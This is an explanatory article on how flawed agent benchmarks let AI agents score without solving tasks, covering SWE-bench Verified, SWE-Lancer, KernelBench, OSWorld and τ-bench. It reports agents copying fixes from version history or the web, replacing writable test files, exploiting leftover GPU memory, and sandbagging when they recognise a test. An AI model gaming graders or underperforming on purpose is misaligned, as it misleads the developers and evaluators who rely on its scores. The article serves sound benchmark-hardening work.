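# Implementation flaws in agent benchmarks: how tool access and poor isolation let agents score without solving tasks

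## How an agent benchmark turns a run into a score

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for measuring what an AI model can do when it works with tools over many steps. The model, called an agent in this role, reads a task, then runs shell commands, opens web pages or executes code, and uses the result to choose its next step. When it stops, software checks what it has produced. The main score is the pass rate, the share of tasks that pass this check. Developers, customers and independent evaluators use pass rates to track models' progress and decide where to use them.

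The pass rate depends on how the benchmark is built as well as on the agent. A badly built benchmark can count a failure as a pass if it lets the agent read the answers or edit the tests, treats doing nothing as success, or uses a check that accepts almost anything.

### One coding task, from bug report to pass rate

A hypothetical benchmark of 500 coding tasks includes one from an open-source Python library for invoices. The library had a bug that subtracted a discount twice when an order shipped in two parcels. Some years ago, a developer fixed the bug and wrote tests for the fix. The benchmark's makers copy the code from just before the fix and use the original bug report as the task text. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the same process for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 such tasks from real projects.

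The agent works in an environment, here a container, which is a bundle of files and programs that behaves like a separate computer. The agent may already have access to the ground truth, the reference against which the benchmark will compare its work. If the benchmark's makers copied the project's whole version history into the container, the developer's fix is on the disk before the agent starts. Users of SWE-bench Verified found agents looking up fixes this way, according to *Background*, a text on cheating in evaluations from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

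To repair code, an agent needs at least a shell and a file editor. Some set-ups add an internet connection so that the agent can install missing packages. This gives the agent another way to get the answer, because the library's public page carries the repaired version. CAISI, the institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access for this reason and later found an agent fetching newer code.

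The scaffold is the software between the model and its tools. It prompts the model, runs its commands and returns the output. Whoever submits the agent supplies the scaffold. Some sources call it the agent harness, which is easy to confuse with the evaluation harness, the benchmark's own software for setting up tasks, running the agent and computing the score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a score always measures the model and its scaffold together.

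The run might take forty steps. The agent finds the discount code, writes a short script that reproduces the fault, changes four lines, runs the library's existing tests and submits. A transcript records all its reasoning, actions and tool outputs, but the score usually depends only on the state in which the agent leaves the environment. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may write that it has booked a seat, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

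The evaluation harness then starts the grader, which decides whether the agent passes or fails. The grader adds the developer's tests, which the agent has not seen, and runs them on the changed code. Some of these tests failed before the repair and should now pass, while the others, called regression tests, passed before and should still pass. The agent gets credit only if every test passes, so the test suite is the ground truth for this task.

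Running the tests executes the agent's code. In many benchmarks, this happens inside the container where the agent worked, alongside every file it left there. SWE-bench Verified restores the original test files first, so when CAISI saw agents edit those files, the edits had no effect. But Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that the benchmark restores only the files on its list. A new file the agent created stays in place, and the testing program may load it. The grader then reads pass or fail from the testing program's report, which was written by the same process that ran the agent's code.

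The harness records a 1 for a pass or a 0 for a failure, then starts the next attempt, ideally in a fresh container. Data left over from earlier attempts can also help an agent reach the answer. In some internal evaluations, Anthropic found that its model Claude gained an unfair advantage from the version history of previous attempts. If the harness records 314 ones over 500 tasks, the benchmark reports a pass rate of 62.8%.

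### Why a multiple-choice answer is easier to grade

In a multiple-choice test, the model returns a letter, and the grading software compares it with a key stored elsewhere. The key may contain mistakes, and the questions may have leaked, but the model cannot open a file or change the key by returning a letter. An agent works on a computer and changes it, and the output to be graded is the state in which the agent leaves that computer.

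Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, trace the difficulty to two features of agent tasks. The setup is complex because designers must supply an environment and tools as well as a question. The result is also unstructured, such as code, file edits or free text, so somebody has to build a special check for it. NIST emphasizes code execution, which lets an agent interact with its environment so flexibly that it opens many unintended ways to solve a task.

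Designers need isolation, which stops the agent from reading or changing the grader, the ground truth or other tasks. They cannot achieve it by removing the tools, because an agent that cannot write files cannot repair the library. Grading on a separate machine is not enough either, since the submitted code still has to run there. Wang and colleagues describe the weaknesses in computer security terms: the agent and grader share an environment, the reference answer is reachable from inside the run, the grader executes or relies on material that the agent controls, or the agent has more permissions than its task requires. An excess permission may do no harm alone. For example, unrestricted internet access does not expose answers if nothing useful is online, but it becomes serious when combined with another flaw.

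### Task validity and outcome validity

A pass is supposed to be evidence that the agent has a particular ability. Zhu and colleagues, who introduce the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, split this inference into two conditions. Task validity holds when an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the designers want to test. Outcome validity holds when the grader reports a pass if and only if the agent has solved the task. Each "if and only if" contains two claims, and either can fail without the other, as the invoice task shows.

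| Condition | How an undeserved pass arises | How an undeserved failure arises |
|---|---|---|
| Task validity | A shortcut: the repair sits in the version history, and an agent that cannot debug copies it | An impossible or unclear task: the bug report omits a detail without which nobody could produce the required behavior |
| Outcome validity | Weak tests: they try a single order, and a patch that handles only that order passes | Narrow tests: they call a helper function by the developer's chosen name, and a correct repair under another name fails |

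Undeserved failures are not rare. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. The engineers found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, and in another 18.8% they checked functions that the description never mentioned. OpenAI picked these tasks because a strong model struggled with them, so the percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark. Still, the engineers found faults in about 82 of its 500 tasks.

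Anthropic reports a more drastic case, in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research results. The grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after repairs to the benchmark and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold. Because both changed, the 53-point gain can't be attributed to the grader alone.

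A benchmark can meet one condition and fail the other. If the agent copies the developer's repair, the discount bug is fixed and the grader correctly passes the run, so outcome validity holds, but the pass is not evidence that the agent can debug. A single flaw can also be classed as a failure of both conditions. τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and counts an unchanged database as success. An agent that does nothing therefore passes these tasks. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a failure of task validity, because the idle agent knows no ticketing rules. Elsewhere in the same paper, they list it as a breach of their outcome checks, because the target state is trivial to reach.

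### The arithmetic of grading errors

Let c be the share of tasks that an agent truly solves, in the way the designers intended. Let f be the false-pass rate, the share of the remaining tasks that the grader passes anyway, and m the share of true solutions that it wrongly fails. Then

observed score = c(1 − m) + (1 − c)f.

The first term counts the true solutions that the grader passes, and the second counts the false passes. If c = 0.40, f = 0.38 and m = 0, the agent solves 200 of the 500 tasks in the invented benchmark and fails the other 300. The grader passes all 200 solutions and 114 of the failures. Those 314 passes give the 62.8% score from above, though the agent's real success rate is 40%.

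The value of f comes from τ-bench, where an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks. Using it for an agent that attempts the tasks is only an illustration, because such an agent may change the database and so fail a task that the idle agent passes.

The formula is an old one. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, apply it to AI models that grade other models' answers, and it has long served in medicine for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In that vocabulary 1 − m is the test's sensitivity and 1 − f its specificity. Solving for c gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

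c = (observed score − f) / (1 − m − f).

Substituting 0.628 for the first term in the numerator gives 0.40. When f and m add up to 1, the denominator is zero and the score gives no information about c.

False passes raise weak agents' scores most, because weak agents leave more tasks unsolved. With f at 0.38 and m at zero, an agent that truly solves 80% of the tasks scores 87.6%, so its real lead of 40 points over the first agent shrinks to less than 25. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. If c is 0.40, f is 0.10 and m is 0.15, the grader wrongly fails 30 true solutions and wrongly passes 30 failures, so the reported score is exactly 40% even though 60 verdicts are wrong.

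A bigger problem for leaderboards is that f can differ between agents. An agent with c = 0.55 that seldom benefits from loopholes (f = 0.05) scores about 57% and ranks below the agent that truly solves 40%. NIST describes this as unfair to models that keep more closely to the intent of the instructions. Repeated attempts also make a false pass more likely. Evaluators often report pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If each failed attempt has a 10% chance of being scored as a success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five failed attempts passes is 41%.

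Correcting a published score requires estimates of f and m, which come from a sample of runs that people have checked by hand. Chen and colleagues find that subtracting the average gap between automatic and human verdicts in the sample gives tighter estimates than the Rogan–Gladen correction. Both methods need a sample that resembles the runs being corrected, because f changes when a new agent discovers a new loophole.

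### Cheating as a fault in the measurement

Many false passes involve no exploitation, because an agent can make a real attempt at a repair, get it wrong, and still pass weak tests. CAISI's term "evaluation cheating" is narrower. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define it as a model's use of a gap between what a task should measure and how its designers built it, "solving the task in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement".

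The definition concerns the measurement, so it depends only on the evaluator's intent, not the model's. The model need not have broken a rule in its instructions, and NIST does not try to establish whether it understood, or should have understood, that a solution was out of bounds. Whether models willingly go against the spirit of a request is an important but separate question. The answer makes no difference to the score, because an agent that finds the developer's repair by accident has demonstrated as little debugging as one that went looking for it.

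Hamin and Edelman divide cheating into two kinds. In solution contamination, the agent gets information during the run that improperly reveals the solution, such as by finding the fix for the discount bug online. In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the automatic grader without doing the intended task, such as by adding a special rule for the exact order in the tests. Much of the literature uses "reward hacking", a term from AI training, for raising a score by exploiting how it is computed. Wang and colleagues apply it to both copied answers and manipulated graders.

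Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish acquired answers from grader gaming by asking whether the agent's action changes the information it has about the answer or what the scoring software does with an answer that is already fixed. The distinction matters because isolation and transcript review work against acquired answers, while grader gaming calls for a better grader.

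All this assumes that someone has stated what the task is for. CAISI judges solution contamination against the realistic setting that the task imitates, in which a programmer with a live bug cannot look up how someone else later fixed it. The programmer can read documentation online, however, so designers who permit internet access in a benchmark have to state which uses are legitimate. A solution is not cheating merely because the designers did not foresee it. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's booking policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, but the grader failed it, which Anthropic considers a limitation of the test.

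### Leaked test questions and models that recognize a test

Solution contamination happens during a run, whereas the older problem of training-data contamination happens earlier, when benchmark questions or answers enter a model's training data. An agent with a web browser can therefore find the answer to a question that did not exist when its training ended. Training-data contamination also affects the same benchmarks. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce either the developer's repair or verbatim details of the task text for at least some SWE-bench Verified tasks.

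No single fix solves both problems. Keeping the test set private prevents the questions from leaking into training data, but it does not stop an agent from reading an answer file in the container. Angulo and colleagues conclude that acquired answers are a property of a single run, so benchmark developers cannot certify in advance that scores will be free of them. The final answer does not help distinguish the cases, because conventional scoring gives a worked-out answer and an acquired one the same point, as Luo and Peng (2026) observe in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*.

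Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, can also distort scores, even in a benchmark with perfect isolation and a faultless grader. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models to sort transcripts into tests and real use, and all of them did clearly better than chance. A model that recognizes a test may underperform on purpose, which lowers a capability score, or behave better than it otherwise would, which raises a safety score. It may also use this knowledge to cheat by exploiting the benchmark's flaws.

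## Expert inspection: a checklist applied to ten benchmarks

Reviewers can find many faults in a benchmark by reading its code and documentation, without running an agent. In July 2025, Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of requirements for this kind of review, and applied it to ten well-known benchmarks. The paper later appeared in the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

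### From 78 benchmarks to 43 requirements

Zhu and colleagues compiled a list of 78 benchmarks. They drew on the announcements and technical reports that eight AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, published for new models between January 2024 and March 2025, and added benchmarks that had won awards at academic venues. Many of the 78 were ordinary question sets. The researchers narrowed the list to 17 agent benchmarks, whose tasks require multi-step reasoning or running commands.

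The researchers drew their requirements from good practice in the 17 benchmarks, faults that others had already reported, their own experience of building benchmarks, and neighboring fields such as software testing. The requirement to isolate agents from the ground truth, for example, draws on good practice in the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench and a fault in SWE-Lancer. Both are among the ten benchmarks the researchers later scored, so the scores do not independently test the checklist. The researchers wrote the isolation requirement with SWE-Lancer's fault in mind, so they were bound to find that fault when they scored it.

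The printable form, UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, has 43 items: 10 on task validity, 20 on outcome validity and 13 on reporting. Reviewers choose the outcome items that match how a benchmark grades. If the grader searches an answer for a key phrase, reviewers check whether an agent could pass by listing every possible answer. If the grader runs tests on code, they check whether people have verified the tests and whether the benchmark's makers measured test quality, for instance by the share of the code that the tests execute.

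Each item earns one point or none, and a benchmark's score is the percentage of applicable items that it meets. Zhu, Jin and colleagues, in *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, the web page that accompanies the paper, give these results:

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Task validity | Outcome validity | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Enters machine-learning competitions | 90 | 100 | 92.3 |
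| Cybench | Solves cybersecurity challenges | 100 | 100 | 69.2 |
| GAIA | Answers questions as a general assistant | 60 | 100 | 53.8 |
| τ-bench | Handles customer-service requests | 100 | 50 | 46.2 |
| OSWorld | Operates a desktop computer | 80 | 66.7 | 46.2 |
| SWE-Lancer | Does freelance software jobs | 80 | 50 | 53.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs bugs in real projects | 100 | 50 | 30.8 |
| BIRD | Turns questions into database queries | 60 | 50 | 46.2 |
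| WebArena | Carries out requests on websites | 40 | 50 | 46.2 |
| KernelBench | Writes programs for graphics processors | 80 | 0 | 53.8 |

Seven benchmarks missed at least one item on task validity, seven on outcome validity and all ten on reporting. MLE-bench is counted for task validity only because its instructions do not name the versions of tools such as Python, whereas WebArena missed six of the ten task-validity items. The percentage scores are based on very different numbers of items. For outcome validity, MLE-bench's 100% reflects one item and SWE-bench Verified's 50% reflects two, while WebArena was assessed on ten.

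Zhu and colleagues found implementation flaws in more than half of the ten benchmarks, and those that give agents tools were especially prone to them. This is plausible, because every tool adds versions, access rights or outside services that can go wrong. A sample of ten is too small to tell how much tools add to the risk.

On reporting, eight of the ten benchmarks did not acknowledge any weaknesses in their design or implementation. Only MLE-bench reported measures of statistical significance, and only GAIA reported the score of a trivial agent, which was a search engine.

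Zhu and colleagues use BIRD to show what fuller reporting could look like. An outside check had put the share of wrong reference queries at 11.65%. Their correction amounts to assuming that this share of the passes, and the same share of the failures, are mistaken verdicts. If the reported score is p₀ and the error rate is e, the expected true success rate is

e + (1 − 2e)p₀.

For the leading entry, a reported 74.9% becomes 69.1%, with a 95% interval from 66.8% to 71.4%, and its true rank could be anywhere from 1 to 13. This result depends heavily on the assumption about grading errors. If the grader instead misjudges 11.65% of the truly correct answers and 11.65% of the truly wrong ones, the Rogan–Gladen estimate applies, and the same 74.9% becomes 82.5%. Deciding which assumption is better requires checking a sample of passes and failures by hand, because counting wrong reference queries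 cannot settle it.

### Isolation, clean-up, frozen environments and oracle solvers

Four of the ten task-validity items are most relevant to tool access and poor isolation. The isolation item requires that the agent have no access to the ground truth. Cybench meets it by keeping the answers in a container that the agent cannot enter, and MLE-bench meets it by separating the submission process from the agent's environment.

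Clean-up means that nothing from one run remains when the next one starts. BIRD lost this point because its harness neither opens the database file as read-only nor resets it between runs. An agent that deletes rows during one task could change the correct answer to a later one. τ-bench avoids this by rebuilding its database each time, and OSWorld does so by running tasks in virtual machines, which are simulated computers that the harness can reset.

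The checklist requires a frozen environment, meaning one that stays as it was when the benchmark was released. A task that relies on a live website breaks this rule because the site's owners can change it. WebArena meets the requirement by supplying its own copies of websites, including a clone of Reddit. However, these copies limit how many requests an agent may send, and an agent can fail solely because it hits that limit.

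An oracle solver is a program, or a stored set of solutions, meant to solve every task automatically. If it fails a task, either the task or the grader is broken. The developers' fixes serve as the oracle solver in SWE-bench Verified, and the reference code does in KernelBench. GAIA, BIRD, WebArena and OSWorld had no oracle solver.

Oracle solvers can miss two kinds of grading error. They cannot reveal false passes, because a lax grader accepts a correct solution just as a strict one does. They can also miss false failures, because they try only one route to each solution. Tests written around a developer's repair will pass that repair even if they reject every other correct one, and this limitation mattered for SWE-bench Verified.

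### SWE-Lancer: tests inside a locked but writable archive

SWE-Lancer consists of over 1,400 freelance software jobs from the online marketplace Upwork, with real payouts totaling $1 million. *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of job. In coding jobs, which range from $50 bug fixes to $32,000 features, the agent changes the software. In managerial jobs, it chooses between proposals, and the grader compares its choice with that of the engineering manager originally hired for the job. The grader checks coding jobs with end-to-end tests, which operate the finished application as a user would. Experienced engineers verified these tests three times.

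Agents worked on the coding tasks by running Python scripts that could read and write files without restriction. The benchmark's test files were on the same file system, in a password-protected ZIP archive. The password kept agents from reading the tests, but anyone can list the names of the files in a ZIP archive and replace them without the password. An agent could therefore replace the tests with one that always succeeds, and the harness would run it and record a pass. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did this would score 100% without completing any of the software tasks.

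SWE-Lancer's makers kept the tests secret but did not protect them from being changed. Elsewhere in the same review, Zhu and colleagues credit the benchmark for using end-to-end tests, which are harder to game than tests of single functions, but this advantage is lost if the agent can replace the tests with its own.

The 100% is the score the design made possible, not an estimate of how much published scores were inflated. In the original results, which Inspect Evals' *SWE-Lancer* reproduces, GPT-4o passed 8.0% of the 198 coding tasks in the public part of the benchmark. A model that routinely overwrote the tests would have scored close to 100%. The flaw is that agents can overwrite the test files, so it does not affect the 265 managerial tasks in the public part.

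UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, the project's online repository, proposes putting the archive inside a second password-protected archive to hide the names of the test files. Keeping the tests off the agent's machine until the run is over would be safer, because the agent would have nothing to overwrite. OpenAI updated the dataset in July 2025, but its announcement mentions only that tasks no longer need an internet connection, not any change to how the tests are stored. Inspect Evals, a collection of benchmark implementations, lists three faulty coding tasks that it leaves out, but this is a separate repair that does not change the archive.

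### KernelBench: answers left in memory and tests of a single shape

KernelBench tests whether a model can write kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU). The agent receives working code in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and has to write a kernel that produces the same results faster. To check correctness, the harness feeds random inputs to both programs and compares the outputs, a technique called fuzz testing.

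KernelBench's harness ran the reference code first and then the agent's kernel in the same process. The reference results could still be in GPU memory when the kernel started, and the kernel could retrieve them by reading past the end of its own data. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes kernels that pass without reading or computing anything, because the harness reads their output from the same region of memory as the reference output.

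This fault came to light through use. The AI company Sakana AI built a system that automatically searches for faster kernels, but outsiders failed to confirm the speed-ups the company announced. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company then conceded that its system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had avoided the correctness check in some cases.

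Zhu and colleagues also report a fault in the tests themselves. The harness varied the numbers in the inputs but kept the inputs' shape and memory layout the same, so a kernel that works for only one shape would pass. In one such kernel, many threads (parallel workers) add up a list of numbers, and whenever there are more threads than numbers, some threads read memory that was never filled. The tested shape never triggered this error.

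In some tasks, the correct output is the same whatever random values the test uses, so a kernel that ignores its input and returns that constant passes. One task applies softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to one, and then averages the shares. For a list of ten numbers, the average is always 0.1. Another task subtracts 2 from each number and replaces negative results with zero, so the correct output is always zero if the random inputs lie between 0 and 1.

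To measure the effect, the researchers sampled three kernels for each of the benchmark's simplest tasks and had OpenAI's o3-mini look for flaws and write a test for each. They checked these tests by hand, then ran them on all the kernels that Sakana AI's system had produced. The share of correct kernels was about 31 percentage points lower than KernelBench's own tests had indicated. This figure may not carry over to other agents, because all the kernels came from one system, and a system that optimizes hard against the tests may produce unusually many faulty ones. The figure also depends on requiring a kernel to work for shapes other than the one in the task, and a programmer who needs speed at a single fixed shape might disagree with that requirement.

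The makers partly fixed this in version 0.1. They changed the problem sizes, fixed tasks whose output barely depended on the input, and added an option to draw test values from several random distributions. The default is still a single distribution, and the announced changes do not include varying shapes or memory layouts within a task. The makers also recommend comparing each result with the hardware's limits. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, and a common high-end GPU can perform at most 990 trillion per second at the relevant precision, so a kernel timed at less than 0.138 milliseconds cannot have done the work.

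Even so, Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab reports that new exploits appear after it patches the known ones, and advises people to inspect high-scoring kernels themselves. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, from Sakana AI, introduces a replacement benchmark with more varied test conditions. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues describe cheat-proof grading of kernels in open competitions as still unsolved.

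### OSWorld: correct work that the grader could no longer see

Design flaws can also make a benchmark underestimate agents' abilities. OSWorld tests agents that operate a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard, and some of its tasks use live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of its 46 tasks for the Chrome browser no longer worked because the sites had changed their layout, addresses or functions since the benchmark's release.

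Many of the graders find the relevant part of a page by a selector, a label in the page's code. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a post on co-author Daniel Kang's blog, gives the example of a label called "search-date". The website removed the label but the grader still looked for it, so agents that had done everything right failed the task.

Zhu and colleagues estimate that the fault lowered the score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points on the Chrome tasks. The blog post omits that the figure covers only those tasks. Thirteen of the 46 Chrome tasks, or 28.3%, are broken, so a 28-point loss assumes that UI-TARS would otherwise have passed all 13. The figure is therefore best read as the largest possible loss. Across the whole benchmark, which has 361 tasks by Epoch AI's count, the 13 tasks could lower a score by at most 3.6 points.

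XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, found broader damage of the same kind. Some sites had started requiring visitors to prove they were human, and others blocked the benchmark's IP address or visitors from certain countries. Speedtest.net had removed the export function that one task required, so a new selector could not fix that task.

A major OSWorld release in July 2025, the same month the checklist paper appeared, addressed many of these problems. In *OSWorld*, a review of the benchmark after that release, the research organization Epoch AI reports serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, including wrong answer keys and graders that are too strict or too lax. Another 10% still depend on live web data. Repairs also make scores from different years hard to compare, because the makers keep revising the task instructions. XLANG Lab has since released OSWorld 2.0, a separate and harder benchmark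 of 108 long tasks.

### SWE-bench Verified: tests that err in both directions

SWE-bench Verified is itself a corrected version of SWE-bench. In *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024), OpenAI explained that the original tests were often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the reported bug. To build the new version, three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

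Zhu and colleagues criticize the remaining tests for being too weak. In their example, a function in seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts, failed to fit a curve to pairs of x and y values when some values were missing. The correct repair drops every pair with a missing value. An agent from IBM wrote a repair that removes missing values from the x list and the y list separately and stops with an error if the lists then differ in length. If x is missing in one row and y in another, the lists have equal lengths and the function pairs the wrong values. In the project's test, x and y are always missing from the same rows, so the repair passed.

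Yu and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the checklist's, had measured how common such cases are by generating additional tests. According to Zhu and colleagues, the additional tests showed that agents had passed 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (5.2%) with repairs that did not resolve the bug. In SWE-bench Lite, another subset of the original benchmark, the share was 7.7%. Correcting the verdicts changed 24% of the top 50 positions on the Verified leaderboard, where small errors have large effects because the leading agents' scores are close together.

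OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores on February 23, 2026, and urged other developers to do the same, but its reasons were different. In the audit of 138 hard tasks, the faulty tests rejected correct solutions rather than accepting incorrect ones. Secondary accounts have obscured the size of the problem. The Decoder, for example, applied the audit's 59.4% figure to the whole benchmark rather than only to the audited tasks.

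Two cases from the audit show how a correct repair can fail the tests. In a task from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function by a name that isn't in the bug report, so any repair that uses another name fails before the first check runs. In a task from the mathematics library sympy, the developer had fixed three bugs at once. The tests cover all three, but the task description covers only one, and models often repaired that one and failed on the other two. The developer's own repair passes in both cases, so an oracle solver would not have revealed either flaw.

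OpenAI's second reason was training-data contamination, which the unfair tests make worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description does not explicitly call for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A model that has seen the project's later history can guess what the tests require, whereas an equally good programmer without that knowledge fails. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it during training. The best score had risen by only six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

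OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. But agents can still look up fixes during a run. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 Max did so in 63% of its successful attempts on SWE-bench Pro.

### What reviewers catch and what they miss

Inspection is good at finding causes. A reviewer who sees that the test archive is writable can identify the fault and propose a fix without running an agent. Inspection can also reveal impossible tasks as well as undeserved passes. Zhu and colleagues ran experiments to confirm the problems they had found, so their claims about SWE-Lancer and KernelBench rest on stronger evidence than a reading of the documentation.

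The results depend on who inspects the benchmark, and SWE-bench Verified is the clearest case. Three engineers approved each of its tasks in 2024. A year later, Zhu and colleagues gave it full marks for task validity, reasoning that its tasks come from real bugs with real fixes and are therefore solvable. OpenAI's audit then found serious faults in dozens of the tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each case, and unlike the earlier reviewers, they had repeated runs of a strong model to show them which tasks to recheck.

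The review also missed flaws that agents later exploited. It credits SWE-bench Verified with complete isolation and a secure evaluation process, but according to NIST, agents found fixes in the version history inside the container. The reviewers had checked that the agent could not reach the host computer's files, but that check does not cover answers stored in the container itself.

Some verdicts in the review are hard to reconcile. τ-bench scores 100 for task validity, although the paper treats the passes it gives idle agents as a failure of task validity. SWE-Lancer lost points under both isolation and exploitable flaws for its writable tests, while KernelBench lost only the isolation point for its memory leak. The review credits WebArena with evidence that its AI judge is accurate, but the paper's main text faults it for lacking such evidence. The judge had accepted a 45-minute walk and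 an 8-minute drive as the answer when the correct answer was 63 minutes.

The checklist weights every item equally, so its scores are a poor guide to how wrong a benchmark's results are. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer without solving anything, yet the checklist gives that benchmark 61.3 overall, slightly above SWE-bench Verified's 60.3. The task-validity items also focus on set-up, so a benchmark can satisfy most of them without testing the intended ability. Epoch AI found that an agent can solve about 15% of OSWorld's tasks using only a terminal, although the benchmark is supposed to measure how well agents use graphical programs.

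Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not hold for later versions of the benchmarks. OSWorld and KernelBench have changed since the review, and the project's repository includes a patch for τ-bench's idle-agent problem. Anyone relying on the checklist has to repeat the review for the version they use. Even an up-to-date review doesn't establish the false-pass rate, which also depends on how often agents exploit the flaws.

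## Agents that do nothing: unsolvable tasks and trivial answers

Evaluators can measure one kind of false pass directly by running a null agent, which does nothing or returns an empty answer. Any points this agent earns can be earned without the ability the benchmark is meant to test.

Testing a null agent requires no AI model, and one run per task is enough because the agent behaves the same way every time. Developers still rarely publish the result. The sample report that Zhu and colleagues wrote for BIRD does so in a sentence or two, stating that a null agent scores 0%.

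A benchmark can be flawed even if a null agent scores zero on it, because a null agent reveals only the flaws that an agent can exploit without acting. SWE-Lancer's test archive is writable, but a null agent would not modify it and would fail. FieldWorkArena's grader does not check answers, but a null agent might not reveal this flaw either if an agent must send some answer to benefit from it.

### τ-bench's impossible requests

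The clearest null-agent result concerns τ-bench, which the AI company Sierra released in June 2024. In each task, the agent handles a customer-service request for an airline or an online shop, and a second AI model plays the customer. The agent must follow a policy document and has tools for looking up and changing records. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong et al., 2025), the paper on the benchmark's successor, lists 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. The airline database holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. When the conversation ends, the grader compares the database with a target state. For some tasks, it also searches the agent's messages for required text.

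In one of τ-bench's sample tasks, a customer wants to change a basic economy flight, or to cancel and rebook if that isn't possible. The airline's rules forbid changes to basic economy tickets and forbid cancellation more than 24 hours after booking. This customer booked 21 hours ago, so the agent may still cancel and rebook. If the customer had booked four hours earlier, the agent would have to refuse, and the right outcome would be an unchanged database.

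τ-bench includes such requests on purpose, and unless a task also requires some text, an agent that stops immediately passes. The null agent's 38% on the airline tasks amounts to 19 of 50. On the retail tasks, Zhu and colleagues found that it passes 6.0%, or 7 of 115.

They compare the airline result with a GPT-4o agent that scored 35%. The null agent beat that agent by a small margin, but it would lose to the best GPT-4o entry (42.0%) and the best Claude 3.5 Sonnet entry (46.0%) on a later leaderboard in the benchmark's repository, Sierra's *τ-bench*. It would still beat four of the six airline entries with published scores there.

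The null agent does even better on τ-bench's measure of reliability, pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. By contrast, pass@k requires only one success. Over four attempts, GPT-4o drops to 20.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 22.5%. The null agent stays at 38% however many attempts it makes, so it would lead the airline leaderboard from two attempts onward.

### Printing the whole database

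τ-bench's text check has a separate fault. The required text can be as short as "4", and the grader passes any reply that contains it. An agent that prints the whole database is therefore bound to include the answer. A plain text search would also find the 4 in a flight number or a date, so a long reply has a better chance of passing than a short one.

Zhu and colleagues found this fault in 2% of the airline tasks (one task) and 3.6% of the retail tasks (four tasks). The agent that prints data leaves the database unchanged, so it also passes every task that the null agent passes. In total, it passes 20 of 50 airline tasks (40%) and 11 of 115 retail tasks (9.6%). Nearly all of the airline passes come from the unchanged database, while the text search accounts for more than a third of the retail passes.

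### What a score of 60% can conceal

Suppose an agent scores 60% by passing 30 of the 50 airline tasks. If these include all 19 tasks that a null agent passes, the agent solved only 11 of the other 31, or 35%. An agent that solved 30 of those 31 but failed all 19 by granting every forbidden request would also score 60%.

| Hypothetical agent | Tasks that inaction passes (19) | Other tasks (31) | Reported score |
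|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 19 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 38% |
| Refuses too often | 19 (100%) | 11 (35%) | 60% |
| Errs in both directions | 10 (53%) | 20 (65%) | 60% |
| Grants every request | 0 (0%) | 30 (97%) | 60% |

Reporting scores on solvable and unsolvable tasks separately removes this ambiguity. It needs no new runs, because the answer key already shows which tasks require no change.

Zhu and colleagues write that τ-bench overestimates performance by 38%, but the table also shows that this holds only for an agent that does nothing. Subtracting 38 points from published scores would therefore be a mistake.

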